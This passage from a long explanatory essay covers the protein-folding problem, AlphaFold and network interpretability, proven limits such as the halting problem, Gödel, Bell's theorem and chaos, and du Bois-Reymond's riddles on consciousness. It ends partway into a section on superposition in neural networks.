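The universe is about 1.4 × 10¹⁰ years old. The argument is sound, but all it rules out is a blind search.

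### Anfinsen's ribonuclease

Levinthal could assume that a protein folds without outside help because Christian Anfinsen had shown this for one protein a few years before. Anfinsen worked with ribonuclease, an enzyme of 124 amino acids that cuts up RNA. Four links between pairs of sulphur atoms help hold it in shape. He and his colleagues unfolded the enzyme with urea and broke the sulphur links with a second chemical, and it stopped working. When they removed both chemicals and exposed the solution to air, the links re-formed and the enzyme recovered nearly all its activity.

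Eight sulphur-bearing residues can pair in 7 × 5 × 3 = 105 ways, only one of which is right. When the researchers let the links form while urea kept the chain unfolded, the product had only about 1 per cent of the normal activity, roughly what random pairing would give. The chain therefore has to fold to pair its sulphur atoms correctly. Since the test tube contained no cell machinery, the sequence had to contain the information about the final shape.

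Anfinsen proposed that a protein settles into the shape with the lowest free energy, which depends on both the energy of the shape and the number of ways the molecules can form it. Levinthal thought a protein might instead stop in the first shape stable enough to hold it, even if another shape had lower free energy. Anfinsen's result also does not extend to every protein. Wells, Newaz and colleagues (2025), in *Unavailability of experimental 3D structural data on protein folding dynamics*, note that a large fraction of a cell's proteins cannot refold in a test tube and tend to clump together instead. Many begin to fold in the cell while the chain is still growing.

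### A small bias is enough

Zwanzig and his colleagues worked out what happens if wrong shapes cost a little energy. In their model each link is either correct or incorrect. A correct link goes wrong at the rate k₀, an incorrect one comes right at the rate k₁, and the links do not affect one another. The average time until all N links are correct at once is

T ≈ (1/Nk₀) × (1 + k₀/k₁)^N

with

k₀/k₁ = ν × e^(−U/kT)

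Here ν is the number of incorrect states for each link, U is the energy penalty for being in one of them, and kT is the typical energy of heat motion. With two incorrect states and no penalty, k₀/k₁ is 2, and the second factor is Levinthal's 3¹⁰⁰. Now let the penalty be 2kT and let k₁ be 10⁹ per second:

k₀/k₁ = 2 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.2707

k₀ ≈ 2.707 × 10⁸ per second

T ≈ 1.2707¹⁰⁰/(100 × 2.707 × 10⁸) ≈ 0.9 seconds

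At body temperature, the penalty of 2kT is about 0.05 eV, roughly a ninetieth of the energy that holds a hydrogen molecule together. It has a large effect because it applies to every link. It raises the probability that each link is correct from a third to 79 per cent, which makes a fully correct chain of 100 links about 2 × 10³⁷ times as common.

The model explains how a chain could find its folded shape, but not how it stays folded. Any of the 100 links in the complete chain can go wrong, so on average the chain loses its shape again after 1/Nk₀, or about 0.04 nanoseconds. Real proteins stay folded largely because parts that are far apart along the chain attract each other once folding brings them together, and the model leaves out this attraction. Zwanzig and colleagues said they did not expect the model to be directly useful as a theory of folding. They wanted only to remove the paradox,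 and the model is good enough for that.

### The folding funnel

The *folding funnel* is a more general picture of a biased search. Each possible shape of the chain is a point on a landscape, and the height of the ground at that point is the shape's energy. Levinthal's random search corresponds to a flat plain with one small hole. In a funnel, the ground slopes towards the hole from every side. The funnel is wide at the top because a loose chain can take a great many shapes, and it narrows as contacts form and restrict the chain. Two molecules of the same protein can start in very different shapes and come down by different routes. The slopes also have dips where a molecule can get stuck for a while.

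Ken Dill introduced the term in 1987. Some researchers prefer a different account, in which the chain folds in a fixed order, in units of about 20 to 30 residues called *foldons*. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (Bustamante, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind this account. Researchers replace some of a protein's hydrogen with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and start the protein folding in ordinary water. Exposed parts of the chain swap their deuterium for hydrogen, while parts that have already folded keep it. The researchers stop the process at different moments and weigh fragments of the protein to tell which parts folded first. Cytochrome c, one of the proteins they tested, always went through the same stages in the same order.

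The foldon account is close to Levinthal's own suggestion that proteins fold along a pathway. Its supporters doubt that a protein with countless routes could avoid getting trapped, and Bustamante and colleagues consider the dispute unresolved. Either account would resolve the paradox, because a protein guided by a slope or a fixed route would not have to search blindly.

### Hard in the worst case

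A protein folds without calculating anything, so the speed of folding does not guarantee that a computer could predict the result. In the 1990s several proofs suggested that no computer could predict it reliably. Many of these proofs concern simplified proteins, such as those in the *HP model*, which Dill proposed in 1985. Each residue is a bead on a grid, either H (water-avoiding) or P (water-loving), and the best fold has the most pairs of H beads that are adjacent on the grid but not in the chain. For instance, the chain HPPH scores 1 if it bends into a U and 0 otherwise. On a flat grid, each additional bead multiplies the number of possible shapes by about 2.6.

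In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding the best fold on a cubic grid is *NP-hard*, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a flat grid. A fast method for every instance of an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that is impossible. If they are right, no fast method can find the best fold for every chain on these grids. The difficulty comes from contacts between distant parts of the chain. If each residue interacted only with its near neighbours, as in the model with independent links, a computer could find the best shape quickly.

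The proofs show that no fast method will work for *every* sequence, but living things use an unusual selection of sequences. In his talk, Levinthal asked whether any random chain of 150 amino acids must have a unique fold, and answered "Probably not." A cell cannot use a protein that takes a million years to fold, so evolution has removed most of the sequences that would make the search hard. Unless physical processes can solve NP-hard problems quickly, a protein that reliably finds its lowest-energy shape within a second is not one of the hard cases.

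Simulating even these favourable sequences takes a lot of computation. A program that follows the atoms in steps of two femtoseconds (millionths of a billionth of a second) needs 5 × 10¹⁴ steps for one second of folding. Researchers found that they could use evolutionary evidence instead. Suppose a positively charged residue touches a negatively charged one in the folded protein. If a mutation reverses one charge, the protein may work badly until another mutation reverses the other. Across thousands of related proteins, the two positions then tend to change together, so a program can infer that they touch without calculating any forces. *Deep Learning for Protein Complex Prediction and Design* (2026) attributes the recent advances in prediction to effective use of this evolutionary information. Like the approximate methods of quantum chemistry, these programs succeed on the cases people care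 about without solving the general problem.

### How prediction succeeded

It is easy to fool oneself about a prediction when the answer is already known. Since 1994, researchers have therefore tested their programs every two years in a contest called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters are about to determine, the contestants submit predictions, and independent assessors compare these with the measured structures. A common score, GDT, is based on how many residues end up close to their true positions:

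GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

P₁, P₂, P₄ and P₈ are the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. A model with 80 per cent of its residues within 1 ångström, 92 per cent within 2, 98 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8 scores 92.5, the average of the four percentages.

In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a neural network from DeepMind, achieved a median score of 92.4 overall and 87 on the hardest group of targets. Its typical error in backbone position was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, recall the organisers' surprising announcement that DeepMind had "solved" the protein-folding problem. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures. The other half went to David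 Baker for designing new proteins, so biochemists had gained some control over folding as well.

AlphaFold 2 starts from a protein's sequence and an alignment of related sequences. It keeps one table of numbers for the sequences and another with an entry for every pair of residues, and 48 successive blocks of calculation update both. Some updates compare three residues at a time, which helps keep the distances consistent. For example, if A is close to B and B is close to C, A cannot be far from C. A final module turns the tables into positions in space. DeepMind trained the network on structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive over several decades.

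Predicting the structure of a single protein is now mostly routine. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, the contestants of 2024 did not miss the overall fold of any target. Groups of proteins that bind to each other are harder to predict. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* classed more than 30 per cent of these targets as highly challenging, and each team got only about a quarter of the challenging ones right. CASP (2026) describes a plateau in performance, and the remaining weaknesses it lists include large assemblies and proteins with few known relatives, such as many viral proteins. Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, report that a team from Nankai University and the national supercomputing centre in Tianjin took several first places in the 2026 contest. The team ran several prediction programs side by side and selected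 among their answers.

Programs that were not built to predict protein structures also depend on a protein's known relatives. In *Dream-Folding-Bench*, Zheng (2026) tested twelve general-purpose coding agents on the 2024 targets without letting them use other neural networks. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5.2, scored 56.9 on average when it could search databases of known sequences and structures, and 24.1 when it could not. The agents came close to AlphaFold 3, the successor to AlphaFold 2, on proteins that resembled a known structure, but got less than half its score on the rest. Standard formulas for a protein's energy were barely better than chance at picking the better of an agent's two attempts.

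### What was solved?

Biophysicists have long divided the folding problem into three questions: how the sequence encodes the shape, how the chain folds into it, and whether anyone can predict it. Bustamante and colleagues consider prediction largely solved and the other two questions open. They call AlphaFold a "complex black box of pattern recognition" that reveals little about the folding process. Proteins still have no set of rules like the pairing rules for RNA, whose chains form short helices that then pack together. In a protein, whether a stretch of chain forms a stable helix depends heavily on the rest of the structure.

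In *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding*, Outeiral, Nissley and Deane (2022) tested whether structure predictors also capture how proteins fold. They compared laboratory data on folding with the intermediate structures that AlphaFold 2 and seven other programs generate before their final predictions. The intermediates carried some information about real folding, but less than simple facts such as the length of the chain.

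Better predictors of the folding process would be hard to check. Wells and colleagues found only six studies that give three-dimensional structures for folding intermediates, each of a single protein. *Predicting protein structures at any folding stage from sequence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes FoldScape, a network trained on simulations because such structures are scarce. Given a sequence, it produces structures for any stage between unfolded and folded. But some of the simulations include attractions only between residues that touch in the finished protein, and so assume the final structure. Others pull the chain apart by its ends, far faster than laboratory instruments do. FoldScape may reproduce these simulations well without showing how a protein folds in a cell.

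*Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives AlphaFold more credit, calling AlphaFold 2 a "better-reduced" description of folding than our best physical theories because the trained network needs far fewer calculations than a simulation of the atoms. It also suggests that better mathematics for describing such networks may one day help people understand both AlphaFold and folding. The "better-reduced" claim is fair for the relation between a sequence and its final shape, which AlphaFold has captured in a usable form, but the comparison with simulation is less fair because a simulation also calculates the steps in between. AlphaFold avoids much of the calculation by leaving those steps out.

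Some researchers have begun to study what these networks compute. Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, examined ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. They ran the networks on a protein containing a hairpin (two strands side by side) and copied the activations for that region into a run on a protein with two helices in the same place. When they copied activations in every block, the output changed to a hairpin in about 40 per cent of cases. When they repeated the successful cases one block at a time, copying the activations for individual residues worked mainly in the earliest blocks, while copying those for pairs of residues worked mainly in the later ones.

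To find out what information mattered in the early blocks, the researchers averaged the activations for positively charged residues and subtracted the average for negatively charged ones. The difference is a direction in activation space that represents charge. Shifting the activations for one helix towards positive and those for its neighbour towards negative made the networks predict a hairpin in some cases, as expected if opposite charges attract. Shifting both strands of an existing hairpin towards the same charge pushed them about 10 ångströms apart in ESMFold's prediction. In the late blocks, the activations for each pair of residues encode roughly how far apart they are.

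Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Structure, Not Sequence*, reached a compatible result for ESMFold by a different method. They found that ESMFold takes most of its information about individual residues from a language model trained on protein sequences, and works out the geometry in its table of pairs. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a text-based language model that learned to predict protein structures. Much of this ability depends on a small set of attention heads, the components that bring in information from other positions, which track which residues touch. Some of these heads already matched repeated words before the model had learned anything about folding.

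*From Observation to Insight* (2026) objects that work of this kind interprets "the *model*, not the *world*". The experiments on charge weaken the objection a little, because they show the networks using a regularity that chemists recognise in real proteins. But the fact that the networks' blocks process charges first and distances later gives no reason to think that a real chain folds in that order. To learn about proteins this way, researchers would have to turn a finding about a network into a claim about a real chain, for example that reversing certain charges will delay one stage of folding, and then test it by making the altered protein and timing that stage.

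## Limits that have stood, and a list of riddles drawn up in advance

Some claims that nobody will ever do something are true. Nobody will write a program that can determine whether any given program will eventually stop, and nobody will forecast where in its orbit the Earth will be 100 million years from now. These claims have much better grounds than Comte's and Driesch's did.

### Programs that check programs

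Turing proved that no tool can always determine whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. His proof begins by assuming that such a tool exists.

Call the tool Halts. It takes the text of a program P and an input, and always reports correctly whether P would stop on that input. We could then write another program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program P and does the following:

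1. It uses Halts to find out whether P would stop when given P's own text as input.
2. If Halts reports that P would stop, Contrary runs forever.
3. If Halts reports that P would run forever, Contrary stops.

When Contrary is run on its own text, it runs forever if Halts reports that it will stop, and stops if Halts reports that it will run forever. Halts is wrong either way, so a tool that is always right cannot exist.

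The proof concerns a single tool that has to work for every program. Programmers can often tell whether a particular program will stop. Turing also assumed unlimited memory. A computer with n bits of memory can be in only 2ⁿ states, so if it gets no new input, it must either stop within 2ⁿ steps or return to an earlier state and repeat forever. With 20 bits, watching it for about a million steps would show whether it stops. With 300 bits, that could take more steps than there are atoms in the observable universe.

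In 1951 Henry Gordon Rice showed that the same difficulty affects nearly every question about what programs do. The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* states the result in terms of partial computable functions, which are the functions that programs compute. They are called "partial" because a program may run forever on some inputs and give no output. Let C be any set of these functions. If a procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program's function belongs to C, then C is either empty or contains all the partial computable functions. So one procedure can settle a question about what programs compute only if the answer is the same for all of them.

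Suppose, for example, that we had a procedure for deciding whether a program ever outputs an even number. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then prints 2. The new program outputs an even number exactly when P stops, so the procedure would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. A computer can easily check whether a program has more than 150 symbols or contains the word "while". People can still prove things about particular programs under the theorem. Whether it applies to neural networks, which are programs of a restricted kind, is a separate question.

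### What Gödel proved

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them, and a mechanical procedure must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a derivation follows the rules. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, states that if a formal system F is consistent and strong enough for a certain amount of elementary arithmetic, F's language contains statements that F can neither prove nor disprove. Seven simple axioms about counting, adding and multiplying are strong enough.

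Turing's result gives a quick way to see why. Suppose F proves only true statements, and can prove or disprove every statement of the form "program P stops on input x". A computer could then go through all possible proofs in F, shortest first, until it found a proof that P stops on x or a proof that it doesn't. That would be a working version of Halts, which cannot exist, so F must leave some of these statements undecided.

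A statement that one formal system cannot prove may be provable in another, so Gödel's theorem does not show that some truths can never be proved, though people often read it that way. Reuben Goodstein proved a theorem about sequences of whole numbers in 1944, using methods stronger than the standard axioms of arithmetic. In 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that those axioms are too weak to prove it. Gödel's theorem also does not apply to every theory. Alfred Tarski showed that a formal version of Euclid's geometry is complete, and that a mechanical procedure can settle every statement in it.

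### Bell's theorem

Physicists can produce pairs of photons (particles of light) that give related results when they pass through polarising filters far apart. In 1964 John Bell proved that no theory can match all the predictions of quantum mechanics if it explains these results in the obvious way, with photons that leave their source carrying instructions for how to behave at each filter. Albert Einstein had hoped that a fuller theory of this general kind would one day replace quantum mechanics.

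A version of the argument from 1969 needs only simple arithmetic. One experimenter sets a filter to one of two angles, and the result is A at the first angle or A′ at the other. A second experimenter, far away, gets B or B′ in the same way. Every result is +1 or −1. If each photon carries instructions for both angles, and the choice of angle at one end cannot affect the result at the other, then all four numbers exist for every pair. Now consider

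S = AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′)

B and B′ are either equal or opposite, so one bracket is zero and the other is +2 or −2. S is therefore +2 or −2 for every pair, and its average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2.

Nobody can measure all four numbers on one pair. Experimenters measure each product on different pairs and combine the averages, which is fair as long as their choice of angles has nothing to do with the photons' instructions. According to quantum mechanics, the average product for suitably prepared photons is cos 2θ, where θ is the angle between the filters. With the first experimenter's filter at 0° or 45° and the second's at 22.5° or −22.5°, three of the combinations differ by 22.5° and the last by 67.5°, so

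S = 3 cos 45° − cos 135° ≈ 2.83

John Clauser and Stuart Freedman obtained a result that violated Bell's limit in 1972, and later experiments ruled out ways it might have been misleading. In 2015 a team in Delft measured S = 2.42 on pairs of electrons 1.3 kilometres apart, too far for light to travel between them during a measurement.

These tests exclude theories in which the results are fixed in advance and no influence travels faster than light. They leave open the possibility that quantum mechanics has a deeper explanation. In David Bohm's 1952 theory, for instance, particles have definite positions at all times, and a measurement in one place can instantly affect a particle somewhere else. Its predictions match those of quantum mechanics.

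### Chaos

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially. The inner planets are an example. Jacques Laskar calculated in 1989 that an error in their positions grows about tenfold every 10 million years. If we know the Earth's position to within 15 metres today, the error after t million years is roughly

15 metres × 10^(t/10)

An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows to only 150 metres after 10 million years. After 100 million years it reaches 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so we can no longer predict where in its orbit the Earth will be. Measuring today's position a thousand times more precisely, to within 1.5 centimetres, would extend the forecast by just 30 million years.

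Astronomers understand the mechanism, which is gravity with small corrections from relativity. They can also still work out probabilities. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau ran 2,501 simulations of the next five billion years from almost identical starting points, and in about 1 per cent of them Mercury's orbit became stretched enough for it to hit Venus or the Sun.

All these limits rest on a proof, a decisive experiment or a measured rate of growth, and they come with stated assumptions, so anyone can check whether a given case satisfies them. They also exclude less than their reputations suggest. Driesch also presented his argument against machines as a proof, but it relied on a false assumption, as did Comte's argument.

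### Ignorabimus

Comte's claim is famous because it failed, and people tend to forget the pessimists who were right. A fairer test would use a list of supposedly unanswerable questions written before anyone knew how they would turn out, such as the one Du Bois-Reymond left.

Du Bois-Reymond began with two questions in *Ignoramus et ignorabimus*, an 1872 address to German scientists and physicians. He imagined having what he called astronomical knowledge of a thing, meaning that we know the position and motion of all its parts exactly enough to calculate its past and future. He was not a vitalist, and he thought such knowledge of a muscle, a gland or a fertilised egg would let us understand how it works as well as we understand the planets. But he thought we would still not know what matter and force are.

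Consciousness was his other limit. He thought astronomical knowledge of a brain would be a great triumph, since it would show us which atoms move when someone feels pain or smells a rose. But it would not show why those movements come with a feeling, because all we would find in the brain is "matter in motion". He applied this even to the simplest sensation of the simplest animal. He also rejected the idea that people might find the answer after thousands of years. In his view, scientists could say *ignoramus*, "we do not know", about ordinary puzzles, but had to say *ignorabimus*, "we will not know", about matter and consciousness.

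The mathematician David Hilbert spent decades arguing against this motto. In Paris in 1900 he presented a set of problems for the new century and declared that there was no *ignorabimus* in mathematics. In Königsberg on 8 September 1930 he said the same of natural science, and added, "We must know – we will know." Gödel had announced his first incompleteness theorem in the same city the day before, in a remark during a discussion.

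Gödel showed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are incomplete, contrary to what Hilbert had assumed. But Hilbert's optimism about mathematics partly survives, because he had accepted in 1900 that proving a task impossible also settles it. His tenth problem was to find a method for deciding whether an equation has whole-number solutions. For example, x² + y² = 2 has four and x² + y² = 3 has none. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no method works for all such equations. Hilbert's eighth problem included the Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed. An AI proved it in November 2026. In *AI and Human Self-Understanding*, the blogger Neuroskeptic (2026) called this something "the best of us thought impossible".

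The first problem on the list, the continuum hypothesis, is the best candidate for an *ignorabimus* in mathematics. The hypothesis says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. In 1963, Paul Cohen completed the proof that the usual axioms of set theory can neither prove nor disprove it. Mathematicians could add an axiom that settles it, but they do not agree on which one.

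### The seven riddles

On 8 July 1880, du Bois-Reymond presented a longer list of riddles to the Berlin Academy of Sciences in *Die sieben Welträtsel* ("The Seven World Riddles"). He considered three permanently insoluble and three soluble but very difficult, and he was undecided about the seventh, free will.

| Riddle | His verdict in 1880 | Where it stands now |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What matter and force are | Insoluble | Unanswered in his sense |
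| 2. How motion began | Insoluble | Changed by physics, partly open |
| 3. How life began | Soluble | Open, with progress |
| 4. Why nature looks designed | Soluble | Answered for living things |
| 5. How sensation arises | Insoluble | Open |
| 6. How thought and language arise | Soluble | Partly answered |
| 7. Whether the will is free | Undecided | Disputed |

Physicists have learned far more about matter than he expected. In 1872 he complained that nobody had taken the first step towards explaining the chemical elements as arrangements of a common material. By the 1930s physicists knew that all atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons, and they had turned one element into another. But he was asking what matter *is*, apart from what it does. Every physical theory describes what things do, so it's hard to imagine a discovery that he would have accepted as an answer, which is partly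 why his prediction has held.

The riddle about motion has changed more. He thought we could picture matter at rest, so something must have set it moving. But in quantum mechanics, a confined particle can never be completely still. Cosmologists can also explain much of the large-scale motion in the universe. About 13.8 billion years ago, all the matter we can see was hot, dense and expanding, and slightly denser in some places than in others. Gravity later pulled the denser regions together into galaxies. Nobody knows what came before that state, if anything did.

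Of the riddles he thought soluble, the appearance of design in living things has the clearest answer. Natural selection explains it, and genetics later supplied the theory of inheritance that Darwin lacked. The origin of life is still unsolved. In 1953 Stanley Miller produced amino acids by passing sparks through a mixture of simple gases and water vapour, and in 2009 John Sutherland's group made two of the four building blocks of RNA from simple chemicals. Chemists do not know how such ingredients became the first cell, but they have found no sign that anything other than chemistry was involved.

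Free will is partly a question about what the words mean. In a 2020 survey of philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, about 59 per cent of respondents leaned towards the view that people can be free even if earlier causes determine everything they do. About 19 per cent thought we have a kind of free will that determinism would rule out, and 11 per cent thought we have none.

### Thought and language

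In 1872 du Bois-Reymond said that nobody would ever understand the higher mental operations from the mechanics of the brain's atoms, and that this needed no proof. By 1880 he had come to believe that thought and language could be explained if one took sensation for granted.

In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind* (2026), the philosopher and psychiatrist Chandra Sripada discusses an ability that Noam Chomsky called the creative aspect of language use. If you passed a clown juggling iPhones on your way to class, you would have plenty to say about it, and no simple list of rules could explain how you chose your words. Descartes wrote in 1637 that no machine could reply sensibly to whatever people said to it. Chomsky thought that science had made no progress since then in explaining how humans do this, and perhaps never would. Sripada believes that language models have made this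 ability much less mysterious.

Language models refute Descartes's claim about what machines could do. They do not refute Chomsky, because engineers built them without working out how people choose their words. Sripada concedes that building something is not the same as understanding it. But researchers can examine a working model, damage parts of it, retrain it and see what changes. The models also show at least one way a physical system can produce this kind of language.

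Sripada makes a similar case about reasoning. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought scientists could explain vision and hearing, because each uses a limited kind of information. He doubted they would ever explain general reasoning. Almost anything a person knows can be relevant to what they should conclude, so he thought the process had no separate parts to study. Language models now reason well about a wide range of subjects, and researchers can examine their internal parts.

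How much this reveals about people depends on whether the models work as we do. In the podcast *Chandra Sripada on How LLMs and Humans Are Cognitive Cousins*, the physicist Sean Carroll (2026) asked Sripada whether the models really think somewhat like humans or have found another way to produce human-like answers. Sripada suspects that models and humans have arrived at some of the same principles. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence for this, reporting that language models develop specialised parts, as human brains do. If systems with such different histories share a feature, it may be a general feature of intelligence. But two systems can divide up the work in the same way and still do each job quite differently, so this is only modest support for Sripada's view.

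Neuroskeptic agrees that AI may lead to a mechanistic account of the human mind, but does not expect that account to be simple. The 1960s chatbot ELIZA worked by a trick, repeating what people typed with small changes, but researchers who look inside modern models have found about as much complexity as the models' behaviour suggests.

### Consciousness

None of the three riddles that du Bois-Reymond called insoluble has been solved in the sense he meant. After 146 years, his claim has held up much better than Comte's, but that does not show that the riddles will never be solved. Consciousness is the one that scientists are still actively trying to explain.

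McGinn, the philosopher who compares us to animals that cannot grasp mathematics, set out his argument in 1989. He accepts that some property of the brain produces consciousness in a natural way. He argues that we cannot find this property through introspection, which reveals our experiences but not the brain, or through our senses and instruments, which reveal only things arranged in space. He thinks we cannot infer it either, as physicists infer things they cannot see, because inference from physical observations leads only to more physical properties and never to one that makes experience intelligible. He concludes that human minds cannot grasp the answer, though other minds might find it easy.

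The step about inference is doubtful, since nobody knows in advance what concepts a future theory will need. Du Bois-Reymond would have found the wave function of quantum mechanics very strange. McGinn can reply that physicists introduced it to explain physical observations, and that nothing similar forces them to mention experience. Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals. A monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, whereas we understand the question about consciousness well enough to argue over it. Animals are therefore no example of a mind that can understand a question but not its answer.

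Another common reply to claims like McGinn's is that vitalists said the same about life. They could not imagine how matter alone could grow and reproduce, and biologists later showed how. Perhaps consciousness only seems different because neuroscience is young.

David Chalmers answered this in 1995. He argued that the vitalists doubted whether a physical mechanism could perform certain functions, such as growth and reproduction. Once biologists had explained how organisms perform them, nothing was left to explain. For consciousness, he said, we can imagine explaining every function of the brain, including how it recognises a rose and produces the words "I smell a rose", and still ask why any of this comes with experience.

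The history largely supports Chalmers on what the vitalists were claiming. Driesch asked how part of an embryo can build a whole animal, which is a question about function. Du Bois-Reymond made Chalmers's distinction between function and experience more than a century before him, when nobody could explain either life or consciousness. He expected ordinary physics to explain the development of an egg but not the feeling of pain. Broad also distinguished the chemistry of ammonia from its smell.

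Dennett imagined a vitalist who accepts every explanation of growth, reproduction and metabolism but insists that nobody has explained life itself. We would tell the vitalist that there is nothing more to explain, and Dennett thought we should say the same about consciousness. Chalmers replied that the two cases differ because we know about our experiences directly and did not introduce them to explain something else. Dennett and others deny that we know our experiences as well as we think. In their view, science has to explain why we are so sure that we have experiences of this special kind, and being sure of something is a function of the brain. So they disagree about whether there is anything to explain beyond functions. The fall of vitalism cannot settle this, because everything biologists explained about life was a function, but it does show that being unable to imagine an explanation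 is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Du Bois-Reymond himself suggested a way the riddle might be solved. If we understood what matter is, we might also understand how it can feel. He called this the simplest hypothesis, and some philosophers now defend a version of it in which even the basic parts of matter have some trace of experience. He had already seen the main difficulty with this view, which is that a crowd of atoms, each with its own consciousness, would not explain why a person has just one.

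Neuroscientists have also found it hard to establish which brain activity accompanies consciousness. In 1998 Christof Koch bet Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. Even if Koch had won, du Bois-Reymond would have said that the riddle was still unsolved.

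## Superposition: the argument that networks store concepts in a tangle

Whether anyone can understand a neural network is the kind of question du Bois-Reymond thought soluble, since it asks how a mechanism does its job and leaves experience aside. Anyone who thinks it has no answer needs a reason that comes from the networks themselves. One such reason is superposition, the idea that a network stores so many features in so little space that its neurons, taken one at a time, mean nothing. The argument has four steps:

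1. A network has to represent far more features than it has neurons.
2. It makes room by giving each feature a direction that involves many neurons and overlaps slightly with other directions.
3. Each neuron therefore takes part in many unrelated features, and its activation has no stable meaning.
4. If the neurons have no stable meaning, nobody can understand the network.

The fourth step turns a theory about how networks store concepts into a claim that networks cannot be understood, even in principle. Many researchers who accept the first three steps treat superposition as an obstacle they can overcome.

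The first step is plausible. People write about millions of people, places and phrases, while one layer of a language model has thousands or tens of thousands of neurons. The third step also seemed well supported. In InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, one neuron responded to cat faces and to the fronts of cars, and hardly any neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. In 2023 OpenAI researchers used one language model to explain the neurons of an older one, and judged about 1.7 per cent of them interpretable by their most generous measure.

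Neurons like the cat-and-car one are called *polysemantic*, and they can exist without superposition. A layer's activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and a feature as a direction. In a layer with two neurons and two features, French text might move the activations by (0.7, 0.7) and a question might move them by (0.7, −0.7). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so the features don't overlap. The LessWrong essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* therefore uses "superposition" only for networks that represent more features than their activations have dimensions.

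### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the effect in networks small enough to draw. Such a network takes a list of feature values, x, squeezes it into a shorter list, h, and then reconstructs the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of the table W is the direction of one feature, and Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The entries of WᵀW are the overlaps between these directions. If two columns have length 1, their overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they point the same way. Training adjusts W and the biases b to bring x′ as close to x as possible.

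With five features and only two numbers to store them in, the network can arrange the arrows as a regular pentagon. Neighbours are then 72° apart and the others 144° apart:

cos 72° ≈ 0.31

cos 144° ≈ −0.81

Let every bias be −0.31, and let each feature be either present (1) or absent (0). The network then reconstructs the features as follows:

| Feature | Overlap with feature 1 | Output if only 1 is present | Output if 1 and 3 are present |
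|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |

If only feature 1 is present, ReLU removes the negative overlaps and the bias cancels the positive ones. Feature 1 comes out a little weak. Arrows of length 1.2 and biases of −0.45 would correct this. If features 1 and 3 are both present, the sum of their arrows points exactly at feature 2, so the network outputs feature 2 instead of features 1 and 3.

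How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each one is present in 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. The chance that two or more are present is

1 − 0.99⁵ − (5 × 0.01 × 0.99⁴) ≈ 0.001

so the pentagon goes wrong on at most one input in a thousand. The alternative is to store two features at right angles and drop the other three. That network would miss something whenever one of the three was present, which has a chance of 1 − 0.99³, or about 30 inputs in a thousand. For rare features, then, overlapping is much the better choice. If each feature were present half the time, two or more would be present in 81 per cent of inputs, and they would constantly get in each other's way.

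Elhage and colleagues found that the change from one arrangement to the other is abrupt, like the change between ice and water. Their networks also arranged features as triangles and tetrahedrons. But they wrote in *Toy Models of Superposition* that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

### Room for many more directions

A space of d dimensions has room for only d arrows at right angles to one another. It has room for vastly more if they only need to be *nearly* at right angles. Two arrows chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√d, which is 0.03 in a thousand dimensions. The chance that they overlap by more than some limit ε, in either direction, is at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among N arrows there are about N²/2 pairs, so the expected number of pairs that exceed the limit is at most

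N² × e^(−dε²/2)

If this is below 1, at least one choice of arrows has no such pair. A network can therefore have at least this many directions:

N ≈ e^(dε²/4)

With a limit of 0.2, the formula gives about 22,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, 490 million in 2,000 and 2 × 10¹⁷ in 4,000. Doubling the number of dimensions squares the number of directions.

But a network cannot use all these directions at once. If k features are present together in d dimensions, their small overlaps with any other direction add up to about √(k/d). In 1,000 dimensions, ten features produce a false signal of about 0.1 along an unused direction, which a bias can cancel. With 250 features, the false signal is about 0.5, half as strong as a real one.

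### Why overlap does not make a network unreadable

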